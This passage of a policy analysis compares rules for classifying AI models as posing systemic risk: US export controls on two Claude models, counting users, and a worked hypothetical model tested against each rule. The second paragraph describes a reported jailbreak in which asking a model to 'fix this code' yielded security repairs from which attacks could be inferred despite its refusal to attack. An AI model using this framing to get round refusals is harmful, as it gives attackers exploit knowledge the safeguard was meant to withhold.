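The US government took a different course in the same month. The White House's June order included a classified test of cyber capability and set up voluntary access to models for agencies before release. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to take both off the market. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

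Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that the administration cited a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that it had learned about from Amazon. By his account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to "fix this code". Fable refused to attack a server, but it would find and repair security flaws in a program, and a user could work out from the repairs how to attack the unrepaired version. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily identified the same flaws. The administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable could return. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible, because a model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code.

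Mowshowitz is a critic of the decision, and the government may have had evidence that it did not publish, but the episode shows how designation works without published criteria. The government acted after release, based on a demonstration. Anthropic had to prove that it had solved a problem without a public test of what counted as a solution, and it flew staff to Washington to seek a correction. Companies could not have evaded such a rule or complied with it in advance. If the government had stated a criterion, such as the ability to find flaws of this kind, it would have had to include Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 or explain why they were different.

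The power to act on a single model is still valuable because no list of thresholds will cover every danger, and the administration used it within days. The Commission has a similar power, but it must consider the published criteria in Annex XIII, and a provider can ask it to reconsider its decision on a known date.

### Counting users

An authority can also classify a model by how many people use it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. They focus on harms that arise only because a model is popular. A chatbot's slight political bias has little effect on any one user, but it could shift public opinion across millions of conversations. Even a model without frontier capabilities could have this effect. Röttger and colleagues judge such harms less severe than those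 from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already happening.

One proposal defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read its output. Each company that hosts a model would count the users who send it more than a minimum number of requests in a month, and the authority would add up the counts for each model. Downloads and media coverage are poor substitutes because they measure popularity, not how many people in the EU use a particular model. Surveys fail too, since most people do not know which model is behind the product they use.

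The addition matters because many people reach a model through another company's software. Suppose 1.2 million people use a model on its developer's website and 40,000 customers connect their own software to it, including one whose app has 900,000 users. The developer would count 1.24 million users from its own records and 2.14 million after adding the app's report. The larger total counts the app's owner twice, which makes no practical difference.

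Röttger and colleagues would require reports from companies with thousands of users, perhaps hundreds of companies, and would treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. Nobody yet knows how many users most models have, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds. Annex XIII already presumes a high impact when a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. That looks low compared with millions of users, although one business may serve many people. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users.

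A company could try to stay below the trigger by releasing a new version every month and dividing its users among the versions. The Commission's guidelines would make this difficult because they treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model.

Reach is a reasonable basis for duties about bias, but a bad one for duties about weapons. The authority learns the number of users only after release, and a single user may be enough to cause the harm. Röttger and colleagues also do not count people who run a model privately on their own machines, as someone planning an attack with an open-weight model might do. They acknowledge that some of the Act's existing duties, such as protecting a model's parameters against theft, have little to do with bias. A reach criterion would therefore subject popular models to some precautions that do not address the reason for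 including them.

They prefer counting users to measuring company size, since a small company may serve many people. That is clearly right for the risks they have in mind. For dangerous capabilities, company size has the advantage that an authority can use it before anyone has trained the model.

### One model under all the rules

Suppose a developer trains a closed general-purpose model called Heron with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, including post-training and the generation of synthetic data. The company earns $2 billion a year from AI. Heron matches the best models on a capability index. In a planning trial, novices with Heron wrote better plans for making a biological weapon than novices with only the internet, but the trial was too small to show whether the improvement was trivial or serious. The evaluators estimate a 15 per cent probability that Heron gives material help.

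Before training, Heron falls below every compute threshold. Its planned compute is 60 per cent of the EU's threshold and 6 per cent of California's and New York's. The company has nothing to notify under the Commission's guidelines. Anthropic's scope rule doesn't cover Heron either if Heron is the company's largest model. If the company has another model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the rule applies to the company, and its risk reports will include Heron once Heron is on sale.

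A threshold on pretraining loss may or may not catch Heron. If its ability comes from better data or a better architecture, its loss is probably low and the threshold catches it. If the company began with an ordinary pretrained model and improved it with reinforcement learning, the threshold may miss it. A capability index catches Heron in either case, once somebody runs the benchmarks.

EU law defines a model that matches the most capable models as having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this puts Heron in the systemic-risk class and gives the company the duties that come with it, but the guidelines do not require the company to notify the Commission. The Commission can designate Heron from its benchmark scores once it learns of them, which may be after release. Hacker and colleagues read the law as also requiring the Commission to show a systemic risk, and the biology trial alone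 would be weak support for one.

A rule based on direct assessment turns on the burden of proof. An authority that must demonstrate the ability cannot do so with a 15 per cent probability. An authority that weighs the costs of the two errors will designate Heron if a missed model does more than

0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7

times as much harm as a false alarm. For help with biological weapons, many people would accept that ratio.

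After its release, Heron attracts customers. Once 10,000 businesses in the Union have registered to use it, the Commission must presume that it has a high impact on the market when considering designation. Heron would take longer to reach the trigger that Röttger and colleagues have in mind. Both triggers depend on popularity, so they would catch Heron but miss an equally capable model that few people used.

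| Rule | Does it catch Heron? | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | No | – |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Yes, if the Commission looks | Probably after release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | – |
| Anthropic's framework | Only through a larger model from the same company | In the next risk report |
| US voluntary access | Only for cyber capability, if the company takes part | Before release |
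| US export controls | Nobody can tell in advance | At any time |
| Pretraining-loss threshold | Depends on where the ability came from | After pretraining |
| Capability-index threshold | Yes | After post-training |
| Biology test, authority must prove the ability | No | – |
| Biology test, developer must disprove it | Yes | Before release, if the test is done by then |
| Number of users | Yes, if Heron is popular | After release |
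| Size of the developer alone | Yes | Before training |

Company size is the only fact in the table that could identify Heron before training begins, and it would equally identify every other model the company makes. If a start-up with $20 million in revenue and modest spending had trained Heron, neither a size test nor Anthropic's framework would cover it. The Commission could still designate the model, but would be less likely to hear of it. If the start-up also released the parameters for anyone to download, a designation some months later could impose duties on the company but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

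The Commission could close much of this gap without amending the Act's articles on classification. Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, which it adopts itself. If it made a score near the frontier a second trigger for the presumption, Heron's developer would have two weeks from the result to notify the Commission, and would have to explain why a model that matches the best models should not be classified with them. A developer could delay notification by not running the benchmarks, so the Commission would also have to require large developers to run them before release, which may need new legislation.
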